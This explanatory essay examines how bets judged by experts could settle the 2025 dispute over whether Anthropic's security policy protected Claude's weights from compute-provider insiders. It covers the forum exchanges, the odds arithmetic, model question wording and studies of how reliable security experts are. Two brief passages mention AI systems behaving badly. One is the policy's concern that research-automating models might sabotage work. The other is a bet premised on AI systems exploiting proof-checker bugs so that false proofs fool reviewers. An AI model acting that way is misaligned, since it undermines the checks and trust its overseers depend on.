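# Betting on expert opinion to settle a disputed claim about an AI lab's security

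## The disputed claim and the offer to bet on an expert's opinion

In autumn 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, argued that the AI company Anthropic was probably breaking its own security policy. Anthropic makes the Claude models and had promised to protect the stronger ones from theft by attackers on a published list. Habryka thought that senior people at the cloud companies that run Claude could take a copy if they wanted one. Anthropic's staff disagreed, and nobody outside the companies could inspect the defences to settle the matter. Habryka therefore offered to bet, with an independent expert's opinion deciding who won.

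### What Anthropic had promised

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections in May 2025, it explained that this matters because people who hold the weights can use the model without the company's safeguards. But to answer customers' requests, Anthropic has to load the weights onto a great many machines, many of which belong to compute providers (cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft).

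The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is Anthropic's published policy on managing catastrophic risk from its models. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that, in older versions, Anthropic defined levels of capability, attached safety and security measures to each, and committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the measures in place in time. The dispute was about version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025. This version required stronger models to meet the ASL-3 Security Standard (ASL stands for "AI Safety Level"), which sets a level of protection against theft of model weights. One example of a stronger model was one that could significantly help people with basic technical training build a biological or chemical weapon. Later in May, Anthropic applied the standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4, as a precaution, before it had decided whether the model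 needed it.

Under the standard, in the words of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company must be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic then sorted the attackers:

| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime groups | State-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
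| Terrorist organisations | About ten non-state actors with state-level resources or backing, able to build novel attacks on previously unknown flaws |
| Corporate espionage teams | Sophisticated insiders |
| Internal employees, as basic insiders | Insiders working under the control of a state |
| State-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | |

A footnote to the words "internal employees" distinguishes basic insiders from sophisticated ones. A basic insider has no access, lasting or temporary, to "systems that process model weights". A sophisticated insider has such access or can request it. Anthropic committed to implementing robust controls against basic insiders but not against sophisticated ones.

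Anthropic added that exclusion on 14 May 2025. Before then it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under state control. In the changelog, it explained that the weapons threat depends on large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, was more likely than theft to cause that. It thought the "relatively small number of employees" who could steal a model did not change the risk much. For models that automate AI research, it was concerned about sabotage by the AI system itself, which requires no theft. Anthropic (2026) calls the change "a minor revision" in its version history. Whether it was minor depends on how many people can obtain the access in question, and Anthropic does not give that number in the changelog.

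The standard also applied to rented machines. Anthropic required itself to document how its models would meet it even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the controls partners must have, which are equivalent to the company's own and include audit logs, access approval and protection against insider threats.

### Habryka's argument

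Habryka made his case at length in November 2025, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. He had sent Anthropic roughly the same report a month or two before, and Zach Stein-Perlman, another critic, had raised the issue publicly even earlier. Habryka published on the day Anthropic announced a partnership with Microsoft and Nvidia, which added Microsoft's data centres to those of Amazon and Google. The argument has four steps.

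1. Anthropic undertook to protect the weights against corporate espionage teams, and it made no exception for teams at its own compute providers.
2. The weights run in the providers' ordinary data centres. Habryka inferred this from the long list of cloud regions in which customers can use Claude.
3. With the backing of a senior executive, a provider's espionage team could get physical access to a machine that runs the model and copy the weights from it.
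4. Anthropic is therefore open to an attacker whom it had placed in scope, and so it is in breach of the policy.

Habryka anticipated two objections to the first step of his argument. The first was that a provider's team might be among the roughly ten exceptionally capable actors Anthropic had excluded. He answered that the attack would need neither a state's support nor a previously unknown flaw, and that if Amazon and Google qualified, far more than ten organisations would. The second was that the provider's people might count as insiders. Habryka took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic, and reported that everyone he had consulted read it the same way.

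The best public evidence for the third step is Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (June 2025). It sets out a design in which the weights stay encrypted except inside a small, verified program. But the technology for sharing encrypted memory with the specialised chips that run the model was not yet well established. Until it was, Anthropic would rely on its compute providers for security in the physical data centre and in the hypervisor, the software that separates different customers' workloads on the same machine. Habryka took the accompanying technical report as a sign that the data centres fell short of what Anthropic was recommending. The announcement supports a narrower conclusion, that part of the defence against a provider at the time consisted of that provider's own controls. Those controls may be good, but they are not a technical barrier that would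 hold if the provider's management turned hostile.

Habryka thought an attempt was unlikely. In the discussion below the post, he put the chance that at least one of the three cloud companies had a team capable of such work at about 50%, and the chance that any of them would think trying to steal a competitor's weights was worth the risk within a year at about 6%. He thought discovery would cause a scandal on the scale of Volkswagen's emissions fraud. He did not call Anthropic's arrangement especially reckless, and he was unsure whether good security at Anthropic was even good for the world. He cared about whether the RSP meant anything. If the company did not follow it, he thought people should know and put their effort into other forms of governance. His complaint was about whether Anthropic was keeping a promise, so it stands even if an attack is improbable.

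### The replies

Dave Kasten had challenged the argument in an October discussion on the same forum. He pointed out that cloud customers very often run their software on machines whose owner they have to trust to some degree. They therefore rely on compensating controls, which are technical and organisational measures that reduce a risk when the ideal protection is missing. Kasten argued that Habryka had shown that the ideal protection was missing but had offered no analysis showing that the compensating controls were insufficient. If Anthropic had worked hard to satisfy itself that Amazon's own processes guard against Amazon's insiders, Kasten said, it would have reduced the risk substantially.

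As Kasten understood it, the weights ran inside a locked-down computing environment that received its decryption keys only when needed, in buildings whose operators already plan for disloyal staff and also host classified work for the United States government. He asked which of these defenses Habryka expected to fail, and said a concrete answer could easily change his mind. He also acknowledged, unprompted, that even a design requiring no trust in the cloud provider might not be enough, since the large cloud companies employ former state hackers.

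Habryka answered that nobody he had spoken to in computer security thought an ordinary cloud data centre was secure against the executives who run it. He said centres for classified work might be an exception, but he believed Claude ran in the ordinary ones. He granted that Anthropic might have negotiated a very different arrangement from other customers, but thought this unlikely. Kasten's objection is strong here, because Habryka was reasoning from data centres in general to an arrangement he had not seen. Kasten had not seen it either, and his list of layers described what he understood to be in place.

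Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied under Habryka's November post. He wrote that the company extends ASL-3 protections to all of its deployment environments, including cloud environments, and had made no exception for any of the providers Habryka named. He would have agreed that Anthropic was in violation if it had made one. He could not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka then asked whether this meant that no provider could extract the weights even with high-level executive support. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that the change of 14 May, which took sophisticated insiders out of scope, dealt with the concern, and added some remarks off the record. The two answers are compatible. The public comment concerns where the protections apply, while the later answer excludes hostile executives from the threats Anthropic promised to protect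 against, and so gives no assurance that the protections would stop one.

Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, defended that reading of the scope in the same discussion. He cited the definition published by CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, as support for a broad sense of "insider". He thought the category was natural because anyone with authorised access is hard to stop, whoever employs them, and a company has its own reasons to keep such people few and well vetted. He doubted that cloud companies have teams for stealing from their partners or that their executives would approve a theft. At the capability level in question, he worried mainly about lone terrorists and small groups, and he thought security that stops most opportunistic attackers was adequate for that threat. He acknowledged that his reading might be the unusual one and said he would press for clearer wording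 in the next version.

Habryka replied that the broad reading would exclude about 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, while he and those he had asked had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky thought 2,000 to 3,000 was far too high, because few people at the partner companies have authorised access to the weights. Habryka pointed out that the footnote refers to access to the systems, which is a much looser condition. Karnofsky then acknowledged that he had been thinking of authorised access to the weights and did not know why the text was worded differently.

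His concession moved the dispute from the meaning of "sophisticated insider" to whether Anthropic's defences would hold. If a sophisticated insider is someone with authorised access to the weights, then a data-centre manager who has physical access to the machines but no such authorisation is not one, and Anthropic's promise covers an attack by that manager. Karnofsky accepted this. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against the groups in scope, including partners' employees who have physical access to machines but no authorised access to weights. He added that the judgement was not his to make and that he did not know every detail of how the company had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka thought the claim that Anthropic was highly protected was probably false, and they did not resolve the disagreement.

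The text leans towards Habryka on the meaning of "insider". The footnote is attached to the phrase "internal employees", and in the changelog Anthropic justified the exclusion by citing the small number of "employees" who could steal a model. In Karnofsky's favour, the footnote draws its line by access and doesn't mention who employs the insider. Another participant checked a report on securing model weights and found one passage that gives company employees as just one example of insiders, while nearly every other passage mentions only employees. None of this would have bound Anthropic. Under the RSP, the company resolves unintentional ambiguities in the text by following the judgement of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, and aims to clarify the wording in the next update.

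### Two offers on two questions

By late October 2025, Habryka had offered Kasten a bet on the state of the defences. He would give 2:1 odds on the opinion of an independent expert they both trusted about whether Anthropic was likely to be robust against high-level insiders at a compute provider. "Robust" here means able to withstand a named class of attacker to a stated standard, but Habryka didn't state the standard. He explained that a full technical case would mean restating much of computer security, and that he expected most people in the field to agree with him.

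Habryka's November offer to Karnofsky concerned the wording of the RSP. Habryka said he would gladly bet on what neutral third parties would consider true, and was about 75% confident that a mutually agreed third party would prefer his interpretation. He proposed no stakes. He had already asked between five and fifteen people, many with some background in security, and some language models, but he had chosen them all himself. The opinion of a reader whom Karnofsky had also approved would have been better evidence. A reader needs only the document to judge its wording, whereas an expert judging the defences has to form a view about machines and contracts that the companies keep private.

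The accusation of a broken promise holds only if Habryka is right on both questions. An expert might find Anthropic vulnerable to attack by a provider's executives, while a reader of the policy might conclude that Anthropic never promised to stop them. Or the promise might be broad and Anthropic's defences good enough to keep it.

Nobody accepted Habryka's offer in either discussion. Kasten responded to the October offer by asking which document Habryka was relying on and what attacks he had in mind. Karnofsky responded to the November offer with his clarification about authorised access, which narrowed the reading Habryka had wanted to bet against. Nobody proposed an expert, a sum or a deadline, and people can pass over a bet for many reasons. Anthropic rewrote the RSP in February 2026, and version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, so anyone who revived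 the November bet would have to specify version 2.2.

### What a 2:1 offer commits the bettor to

Odds are the ratio of the two stakes. A person who offers 2:1 risks two units to win one. Suppose Habryka stakes $200 against Kasten's $100. If the expert says "not robust", Habryka wins $100, and if the expert says "robust", he loses $200.

Let *p* be the probability that the expert says "not robust". Habryka's expected gain, in units of $100, is

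*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 2 = 3*p* − 2.

His expected gain is zero when *p* is two thirds, which is his break-even probability. Above two thirds, he expects to profit. The person on the other side risks one unit to win two, so they break even if the chance of "robust" is one third. In general, someone who risks *a* to win *b* breaks even when their chance of winning is *a* / (*a* + *b*).

Both sides can expect to gain from the same bet if they disagree enough. If Habryka puts *p* at 90%, he expects to make $70 on these stakes. If Kasten puts it at 50%, he expects to make $50. One of them has misjudged the expert, but both expect to profit because each thinks the other is wrong.

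Habryka's 75% in November was a level of confidence, and it corresponds to a break-even point at odds of 3:1. Someone that confident who offered 2:1, staking $200 against $100, would expect to make $25. The October offer implies only that Habryka put his chance of winning at two thirds or more, if he meant it and cared only about the money. If a person gives that minimum of two thirds to the expert finding Anthropic not robust, gives 75% to the third party siding with Habryka on the text, and treats the two as independent, the chance of winning both bets, as the combined accusation requires, is one half.

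All these probabilities concern the verdict, meaning the answer that the chosen expert or panel gives. People betting on an election do not need an expert, because officials count the votes, but there is no such count for the strength of a defence. A bet on whether someone steals the weights within a year would hardly help. A skilled thief might go unnoticed, and on Habryka's own figure of about 6%, the three cloud companies would probably make no attempt that year, however weak the defences were.

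A bet on an expert's verdict can be settled, but the bettor has to predict the expert's opinion as well as the facts. Suppose a bettor thinks Anthropic's defences are as likely to hold as to fail. She gives the expert a 90% chance of saying "not robust" if they would fail, and a 50% chance even if they would hold, because an outsider cannot see any special arrangements and will assume the usual ones. Her probability for a verdict of "not robust" is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 70%. Offering 2:1 odds breaks even at two thirds, so she can expect a profit without believing that the defences are more likely to fail than to hold. Someone convinced that the defences are weak might refuse the same bet if he expected the expert to defer to the company's audits.

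## Write the question the expert will answer

The outcome of the bet Habryka offered Kasten would depend on what the expert took "robust" to mean. Two experts with the same view of the defences could give opposite verdicts if one took the word to mean that theft would be hard and the other that it would be impossible. To avoid this, the bettors need to agree on the attacker, the standard and the date before they approach an expert.

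### Three questions in one accusation

The claim that Anthropic broke its policy by leaving the weights exposed to its compute providers combines three questions:

- The defence question: would the defences withstand a hostile insider at a provider?
- The wording question: did the RSP promise protection against that person?
- The breach question: did Anthropic therefore break the policy?

The defence question is technical, and an engineer who has secured data centres can answer it without having read the RSP. The wording question is about what a text means, so it needs someone used to reading contracts or regulations. For example, Habryka argues in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that if outside executives count as "insiders", Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to the heads of competing companies, in return for a promise not to use them, and still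 comply with its policy. Judging that argument means deciding how much an absurd consequence should count against a reading, and technical knowledge of servers doesn't help with that.

The answer to the breach question doesn't necessarily follow from the answers to the other two, because the standard is loosely worded. Anthropic wrote that it would "evaluate whether" its measures made it highly protected against "most attackers' attempts". A company could be open to one attacker on its list and still be highly protected against most attempts. It could also have evaluated its measures honestly and reached the wrong answer. Whether either case is a broken promise is a question for someone who judges compliance, such as a lawyer or an auditor.

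Habryka offered Kasten a bet on the defence question alone. Kasten could have lost it and still denied that Anthropic had broken its policy.

### What the bettors have to fix

The defence question needs the most work. The bettors should write down who orders the attack and how many people carry it out, because the executive-backed team Habryka had in mind is much stronger than a lone technician. An executive can tell supervisors to look away. They should also name the provider. Habryka understood Microsoft's data-centre security to be substantially worse than Google's or Amazon's, though he wasn't confident of this. An expert who thinks that two providers would withstand the attack and one would not could reasonably answer yes or no to "robust against insiders at a compute provider".

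The question should also list what the attackers can already do when they begin, because the word "access" is ambiguous and had already caused the misunderstanding between Habryka and Karnofsky. It can mean being able to walk up to a machine, log in to it, or read the weights with permission, and Karnofsky pointed out that even people with permission may be unable to take a copy away. The question should also state how much money and time the attackers have, since an expert may think a defence would hold for a week but not for a year.

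The question should define the stolen asset as a complete and usable copy of one model's weights. Habryka also worried about an executive at another company working out a model's design from its weights. If the question mentions only "the model", one expert might count the loss of design details as theft and another might not. The question should also specify whether an encrypted copy without the key counts.

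The standard of success depends on whether the expert counts deterrence as a defence. An expert who does may call Anthropic robust because no executive would risk the scandal of an attempted theft. If the bet is about the strength of the defences, the question should include the assumption that an attempt takes place. It should also specify whether catching the thieves afterwards counts as a success for the defenders. If the thieves took weights, it probably should not, since they might already have passed on a copy.

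The date matters because the set of machines in question changes over time. Habryka made his October offer before Anthropic announced that Microsoft's data centres would host Claude, so an expert answering in December would have had to consider more machines than either bettor had in mind. A date in the past also prevents later improvements from changing the answer.

The bettors then have to say whether the expert may use only public documents or will also see the contracts between Anthropic and its providers, since honest experts can disagree when they have seen different documents.

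"Likely" is harder to pin down than it looks, because two probabilities are involved. One is the chance that an attempt succeeds. The other is the expert's confidence about how good the defences are. Suppose the bettors call the defences robust if at most one attempt in ten would succeed. An expert is 70% sure that Anthropic has negotiated special protections, in which case 5% of attempts would succeed. She gives a 30% chance to ordinary arrangements, under which 85% would succeed. She thinks the defences are likely to be robust, with a probability of 70%. But her overall chance that an attempt succeeds is

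0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.29,

or nearly three times the limit. Asked whether the defences are likely to meet the standard, she says yes. Asked whether the chance of a successful theft is below one in ten, she says no. The bettors have to choose one of these questions and put a number on it. In a forum discussion about the origin of covid, one participant had proposed a bet of this kind. It would pay if, within two years, an agreed third party put more than 90% probability on an identified animal source and not on a laboratory escape.

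Finally, the bettors have to decide what voids the bet and returns their stakes. Obvious cases are that the expert withdraws, that the promised evidence doesn't arrive by the deadline, or that the expert can't tell who is right. The last of these needs a limit, because otherwise a cautious expert can always say that more information would help, and the bet will never pay out.

### A lock and a proof checker

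Two wagers on technical claims show how far bettors can get with a few lines of text, and what they tend to leave open.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds bet a co-author of the paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that nobody would soon produce a mechanical lock with a mathematical proof that it cannot be picked. He staked $10,000 against the co-author's $1,000. He wins at the end of 2026 if there is no such design, if the proof doesn't cover picking, or if manufacturers have made fewer than three consistent copies. Otherwise, the bet runs to the end of 2027. Hatfield-Dodds wins if anyone picks one of the locks, and the co-author wins if experts have made credible attempts, for example in an open challenge at the hacker conference Defcon, and failed.

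He added two conditions to rule out easy ways to win. The design must allow at least a thousand distinct keys, and the people trying to pick the lock must be able to study the design in advance, so that the lock can't pass merely because its workings are secret. A bettor asking about a lab's defences should likewise specify whether the imagined thieves know how those defences work.

The bettors did not define "pick". A bystander suggested that they should, and thought a purpose-built device should probably count unless it was something like a robot arm that took the master key out of Hatfield-Dodds's pocket. Another participant replied that finding an adequate definition was a large part of the challenge of verifying a lock, so the bettors should let a trusted arbiter judge the definition used in the proof. They chose Raemon of the LessWrong team in advance, who said he knew little about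 the field and would probably follow his colleagues' majority vote. They also left him to decide which attempts were "credible".

The void clause applies if it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, or if nobody made a credible attempt to pick one. Each bettor then gives half of his stake to charity, which would cost Hatfield-Dodds $5,000 and his opponent $500. A void bet that returns the stakes in full doesn't penalise the person who offered the longer odds. The co-author later put his own chance of winning below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had. The bet may therefore end without any expert trying to pick a verified lock, and the result would be little evidence of whether one can be picked.

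In 2026 two specialists in formal verification, Max and Thomas, bet $256 on Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A soundness bug in such a program allows it to accept a proof of something false. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes a flawed AI-generated proof that meets these conditions:

- The proof passes Comparator, a tool that checks a submitted proof against a trusted statement of the theorem.
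- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining it and discuss it on the Lean community's chat forum.
- It still takes at least 48 hours for anyone to discover the flaw, which may be a subtle error in how the theorem is stated or a subtle bug in Lean.

The loser pays the winner's chosen charity. Both men expected more soundness bugs and thought AI systems would exploit them. They disagreed about how long experts would be fooled, and the 48-hour limit expresses that disagreement as a number. The limit also rules out some cases they might have argued about. A programmer had already used a bug in Lean to produce a fake result on the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, but Max accepted that it had no bearing on the bet because anyone who reviewed the proof could find the cheat.

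Max and Thomas named no arbiter in their announcement, although "experienced", "subtle" and "some time" all leave room for dispute. The wording also lets Max win only if someone finds the flaw. If an AI system produced a false proof so good that nobody noticed within the year, the outcome would be worse than Max predicted, but he would lose the bet. A bet on whether anyone discovers a theft of weights has the same weakness. The expert should therefore judge what would happen if someone tried to steal the weights, rather than whether anyone has reported an attempt.

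### Two bets that went wrong

The astronomer Martin Rees predicted on the website Long Bets that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as a terror attack. The psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side in 2017 for $400, with the winnings going to charity (Rees 2021, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*). The terms named the health agencies whose casualty figures would count and excluded deaths that a pathogen caused only indirectly, but they included no method for deciding whether an event was a bioerror.

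Covid then killed far more than a million people. Rees had worded the bet to exclude natural pandemics, so the outcome depended on whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. When the bet came due in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner. But the two men agreed that they could not dismiss a leak, so they postponed the decision. In *Betting men*, Pinker (2024) writes that neither had expected the cause to be so ambiguous, and calls the bet "too-vague-to-settle".

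Rees and Pinker repaired their bet in 2022 by agreeing on a clear test. According to the journalist Matt Ridley, who thinks a lab leak is the probable explanation, Rees would win if two of 11 listed public health agencies had stated by the end of 2024 that a leak was more likely than not. It was a poor test. Ridley found that most of the agencies had expressed no view and that one no longer existed, and he thought the Chinese agency and the World Health Organization would never blame a Chinese laboratory. The bettors settled the bet with a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), which resolved as "No". Pinker won, although he had told Ridley that he put the probability of a leak at 0.6. He acknowledged that winning did not resolve the scientific question.

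The original terms had no provision for an unknown cause, and the repaired terms treated the agencies' silence as a win for Pinker. The wording must cover the case where nobody can establish the fact, and should return the stakes if that happens. Metaculus has an "Ambiguous" outcome for this, which it used for another question on the subject, *Will any body of the US federal government conclude that COVID-19 originated* (2021). In a bet on Anthropic's defences, either side can lose because Anthropic keeps its arrangements private. Habryka can lose this way if "robust" wins unless the expert finds a specific weakness, and Kasten can if "not robust" wins unless the expert sees proof of protection.

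The other failure came from an undefined word. In 2025 the betting exchange Polymarket ran a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. The rules, reproduced in Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?* (2025), required a photograph or video taken between 22 May and 30 June, excluded edited and AI-generated images, and based the decision on "a consensus of credible reporting", but they did not define "suit". In late June Zelensky wore what 404 Media describe as a tailored jacket and a button-up shirt to a NATO summit.

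Polymarket sends disputes to UMA, a system in which holders of a digital token vote on the answer. According to DL News, voters cast secret ballots and those in the minority pay a penalty. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* reports that more than 92% of the voting power went against "Yes" in three successive votes, and that the market resolved to "No" on 8 July after $242 million of trading. Protos' *Polymarket’s $58M Zelenskyy suit bet will be decided today* lists the BBC and Reuters among the outlets on the "Yes" side. Critics said that large token holders could collude with bettors, but UMA's chief executive told DL News that he had seen no evidence of it.

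The vote can be explained without collusion. The Defiant's *Polymarket caught in crossfire over Zelenskyy suit bet* reports that UMA had ruled in May that a similar outfit was not a suit. A voter who expects others to follow that ruling, and who will pay a penalty for being in the minority, has a reason to follow it too. Traders seem to have reasoned similarly, since "Yes" never traded above 20 cents on the dollar in the final window. By then the price was mainly a forecast of the vote, and an outsider could learn little from it about the jacket.

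Bettors should define the word that decides the bet and test the definition on borderline cases before staking any money. Habryka and Kasten could each have written down who should win if a provider's team obtained an encrypted copy but no key, or if Anthropic noticed the theft an hour after it happened. If any of their answers differed, they would have known that they needed to define "robust" more precisely.

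### Model wording

The figures below are examples, and the bettors should negotiate their own. Each question is about the judge's own view, not what the judge expects other experts to think. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Did COVID-19 originate in a lab in Wuhan, China?* had a companion question in which forecasters predicted the crowd's consensus on the original. Only the companion counted towards scores, and the organisers admitted that people could answer the original dishonestly to improve their score on the companion. An expert with money on the verdict would be similarly tempted to answer dishonestly.

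**The defence question**

> Consider the Claude models that Anthropic was protecting under the ASL-3 Security Standard on 1 December 2025, and every compute provider running them on that date. Suppose a senior executive of one provider orders a team of ten employees to obtain a complete, usable copy of one model's weights. Anthropic has not authorised the executive or the employees to read the weights. The team knows how the defences work and has 90 days, $1 million, and whatever physical and administrative access the executive can arrange inside the company. The defences include the provider's own controls, and they succeed if nobody in the team ever holds a usable copy. Detection after that point does not count. The defences are robust if they would succeed against this team in at least nine attempts out of ten at the weakest provider. Using only the agreed file of evidence, give your probability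 that the defences were robust. Answer "robust" if it is 60% or more, "not robust" if it is 40% or less, and "cannot be determined" if it lies in between or the evidence does not allow you to give a figure.

**The wording question**

> Read version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, with its footnotes and changelog, as an informed outsider would have read it on 1 December 2025. Did the ASL-3 Security Standard require protection against the team in the defence question? Answer "covered", "not covered" or, if the text supports both readings about equally well, "cannot be determined".

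The question includes the words "informed outsider" because the RSP lets Anthropic's leadership resolve ambiguities in it. A judge who applied that clause would adopt the company's reading, so there would be nothing to bet on.

**The breach question**

> Assume that the defences were not robust against the team in the defence question, and that the policy covered that team. Assume also that Anthropic had evaluated its defences in good faith and concluded that they met the standard. Did Anthropic break its policy? Answer "broken", "not broken" or "cannot be determined".

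Because the breach question starts from stated assumptions, three judges can work without waiting for each other. People who want to bet on only one question can use it alone. In a bet on the whole accusation, the accuser wins if the answers are "not robust", "covered" and "broken". The other side wins if any judge answers "robust", "not covered" or "not broken". Otherwise, at least one judge could not determine the answer, and the bet is void. If panels replace the single judges, the bettors also need a rule for combining votes, because majorities on the separate questions can together imply a conclusion that most members reject.

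## Choose the expert or the panel

An expert's verdict is evidence about Anthropic's defences only if she would probably have answered differently had the defences been different. Two rates measure this. Her hit rate is the chance that she says "not robust" when the defences are not robust, and her false-alarm rate is the chance that she says it when they are. Someone skilled at finding weaknesses will have a high hit rate, but the bettors also need her false-alarm rate to be low.

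### What a verdict is worth

If an expert has a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3, she is three times as likely to say "not robust" about defences that would fail as about defences that would hold. This ratio, 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, is the likelihood ratio of her verdict. Multiplying the prior odds of failure by it gives the updated odds. Someone who thought the defences equally likely to fail or hold would move from 1:1 to 3:1, or a 75% chance of failure, on hearing "not robust".

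If the expert always gives one of the two answers, she says "robust" about 10% of failing defences and 70% of sound ones. Her approval is seven times as probable if the defences hold as if they fail, so it would lower the same person's probability of failure from 50% to 12.5%. Her approval is stronger evidence than her criticism because she approves only 10% of failing defences but criticises 30% of sound ones.

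An expert who calls nearly every system insecure might have a hit rate of 0.99 and a false-alarm rate of 0.9. Her ratio is 1.1, so "not robust" moves an even chance only to about 52%, because she would have said it about almost any system. If she said "robust", that would be strong evidence, with a ratio of ten in the other direction, but she says so about only one sound system in ten.

This matters for Habryka's offer, because his case rested on ordinary data centres and Anthropic's arrangement may differ. An expert who answers from general knowledge of data centres will say "not robust" whether or not Anthropic has negotiated something better, so her ratio on that point is close to 1. The bettors need someone who has examined unusual arrangements as well as ordinary ones. They could also ask each candidate how often she has told a client that a system was good enough.

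### How accurate security experts have been

Researchers can rarely check security experts' estimates against real outcomes, but Holm, Sommestad and colleagues did so in *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks* (2012). They surveyed 15 participants in Baltic Cyber Shield, a military-style exercise in which 16 attackers tried to break into networks run by six defending teams. Before the exercise, the participants estimated the chance that an attacker could run code on a defended machine in each of eight scenarios. The researchers could check the estimates for one scenario. A model fitted to the experts' answers predicted that 80.5% of attacks in that scenario would succeed, but 56 of 169 (33.1%) did. The individual estimates ranged from 50% to 99%, so all of them were too high.

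The experts may have done better than this suggests, because the survey did not define "attack". The researchers counted each burst of attempts against one service as an attack. By that definition, the experts greatly overestimated the attackers. If the experts had in mind a sustained effort against one machine, they somewhat underestimated the attackers, who got into all seven types of machine at least once, a success rate of 100%. The researchers also did not know whether the attackers had the access to each service that the scenario assumed. If the experts did overestimate the attackers, people with the same habit would have a high false-alarm rate when judging Anthropic.

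*Indicators of expert judgement and their significance* (Holm, Sommestad and colleagues, 2014) used four cyber security surveys with 271 participants to test what predicts an expert's calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the stated things turn out true. Agreement with the other participants correlated with calibration, at an average of 0.407. Experience and self-rated expertise did not correlate significantly with it, though bettors will be tempted to choose by reputation and length of career. The link with agreement is moderate and may be weaker in a case like Anthropic's, where outside experts could agree because they all lack the same facts.

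Even a well-chosen expert may not give the same answer twice. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 users of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard method for rating the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10, to score four flaws each. About 60% followed the official guidance and classed an attack through a malicious PDF file as local to the victim's computer, while 40% said it came over the network. They split in about the same proportion on whether the damage from various flaws would spread beyond the faulty component.

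Nine months later, 59 of the raters rescored two of the same flaws, and 68% put at least one in a different severity band, such as "high" instead of "medium". Of the 118 repeated ratings, 27 went up and 24 went down, so the changes look like noise rather than a shift toward higher severity.

Wunder and colleagues deliberately picked parts of CVSS known to cause arguments, so their figures probably overstate the inconsistency of everyday scoring. CVSS also rates how bad a flaw is, not whether a defended system would hold. The study is still useful to bettors because it found that years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy, while people who consulted the official documents as they worked did better. One participant also admitted choosing an attack type arbitrarily to force the low score he or she thought the flaw deserved. An expert answering the defence question could likewise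 decide on "not robust" first and then pick a probability below 40%. The bettors should therefore ask for written reasons that follow the definitions in the question.

Describing a threat in a more structured way may help, though probably not everyone. *A Test of Structured Threat Descriptions for Information Security* reports that a structured format did not make ratings depend less on the rater overall, but there were strong signs that it did among the most expert raters. Less certain raters also tended to give lower severity ratings, so a hesitant expert might lean towards "robust".

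Judgements about people also seem to vary. In *Judgements about loyalty*, a study of Swedish security vetting, Malmgren and Dahl found that, of the foreign connections they assessed, participants considered fewer than half relevant, contrary to policy guidance. A provider's defence against its own staff depends partly on vetting, so an expert should not assume that vetting follows its rules.

### Recent estimates of AI-related cyber risk

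Newer studies have asked experts about attacks that use AI. These questions are closer to the subject of the bet, but they have no known answers to score the experts against. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop in which seven security experts estimated the chance that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware with an AI model's help. The organisers told them that the chance was 25% without the model, and showed them the hardest hacking puzzle the model could solve. They split the experts into two groups and gave both the same material.

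The first group thought that solving hard puzzles would help criminals with limited skills a great deal, while the second thought that real malware work was much messier than puzzles. For the fourth of the five puzzles, the first group ended at 55% to 60% and the second at 33%, leaving out two experts who had misread the question. Discussion had brought people closer to their own group. One expert in the first group went from 40% to 55% after hearing colleagues who had started at 55% and 60%, and might have gone down instead in the second group.

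In a larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine experts for estimates about a ransomware scenario, with a range of plausible values around each. An expert who knows that her view is unusual has some reason to give a wider range. The correlation between the width of the range and the estimate's distance from the group's average varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts were therefore about as confident when they disagreed with the group as when they agreed with it. One expert also gave an estimate three times lower than the supplied baseline, apparently having overlooked it.

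Language models are a cheaper source of opinions, and Habryka had already consulted some about the wording of the RSP. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave models five expert personas and asked them to estimate how AI agents had scored on three hacking benchmarks. The panels saw the other agents' results. Estimates from the two leading models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the average correlation on two of the benchmarks fell below zero.

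This suggests that language models can make good use of relevant evidence but are of little use without it, and the relevant evidence about Anthropic is private. Five personas on one model are also unlikely to make independent mistakes. Murray and Quarks' team found that their simulated experts disagreed with each other less than the human experts did. Language models are better used to test the question for ambiguity. Lorenz and Fritz traced one disagreement between their panels and human experts to ambiguous wording, and got consistent estimates after changing it. Bettors could use a model to look for such ambiguities before consulting an expert.

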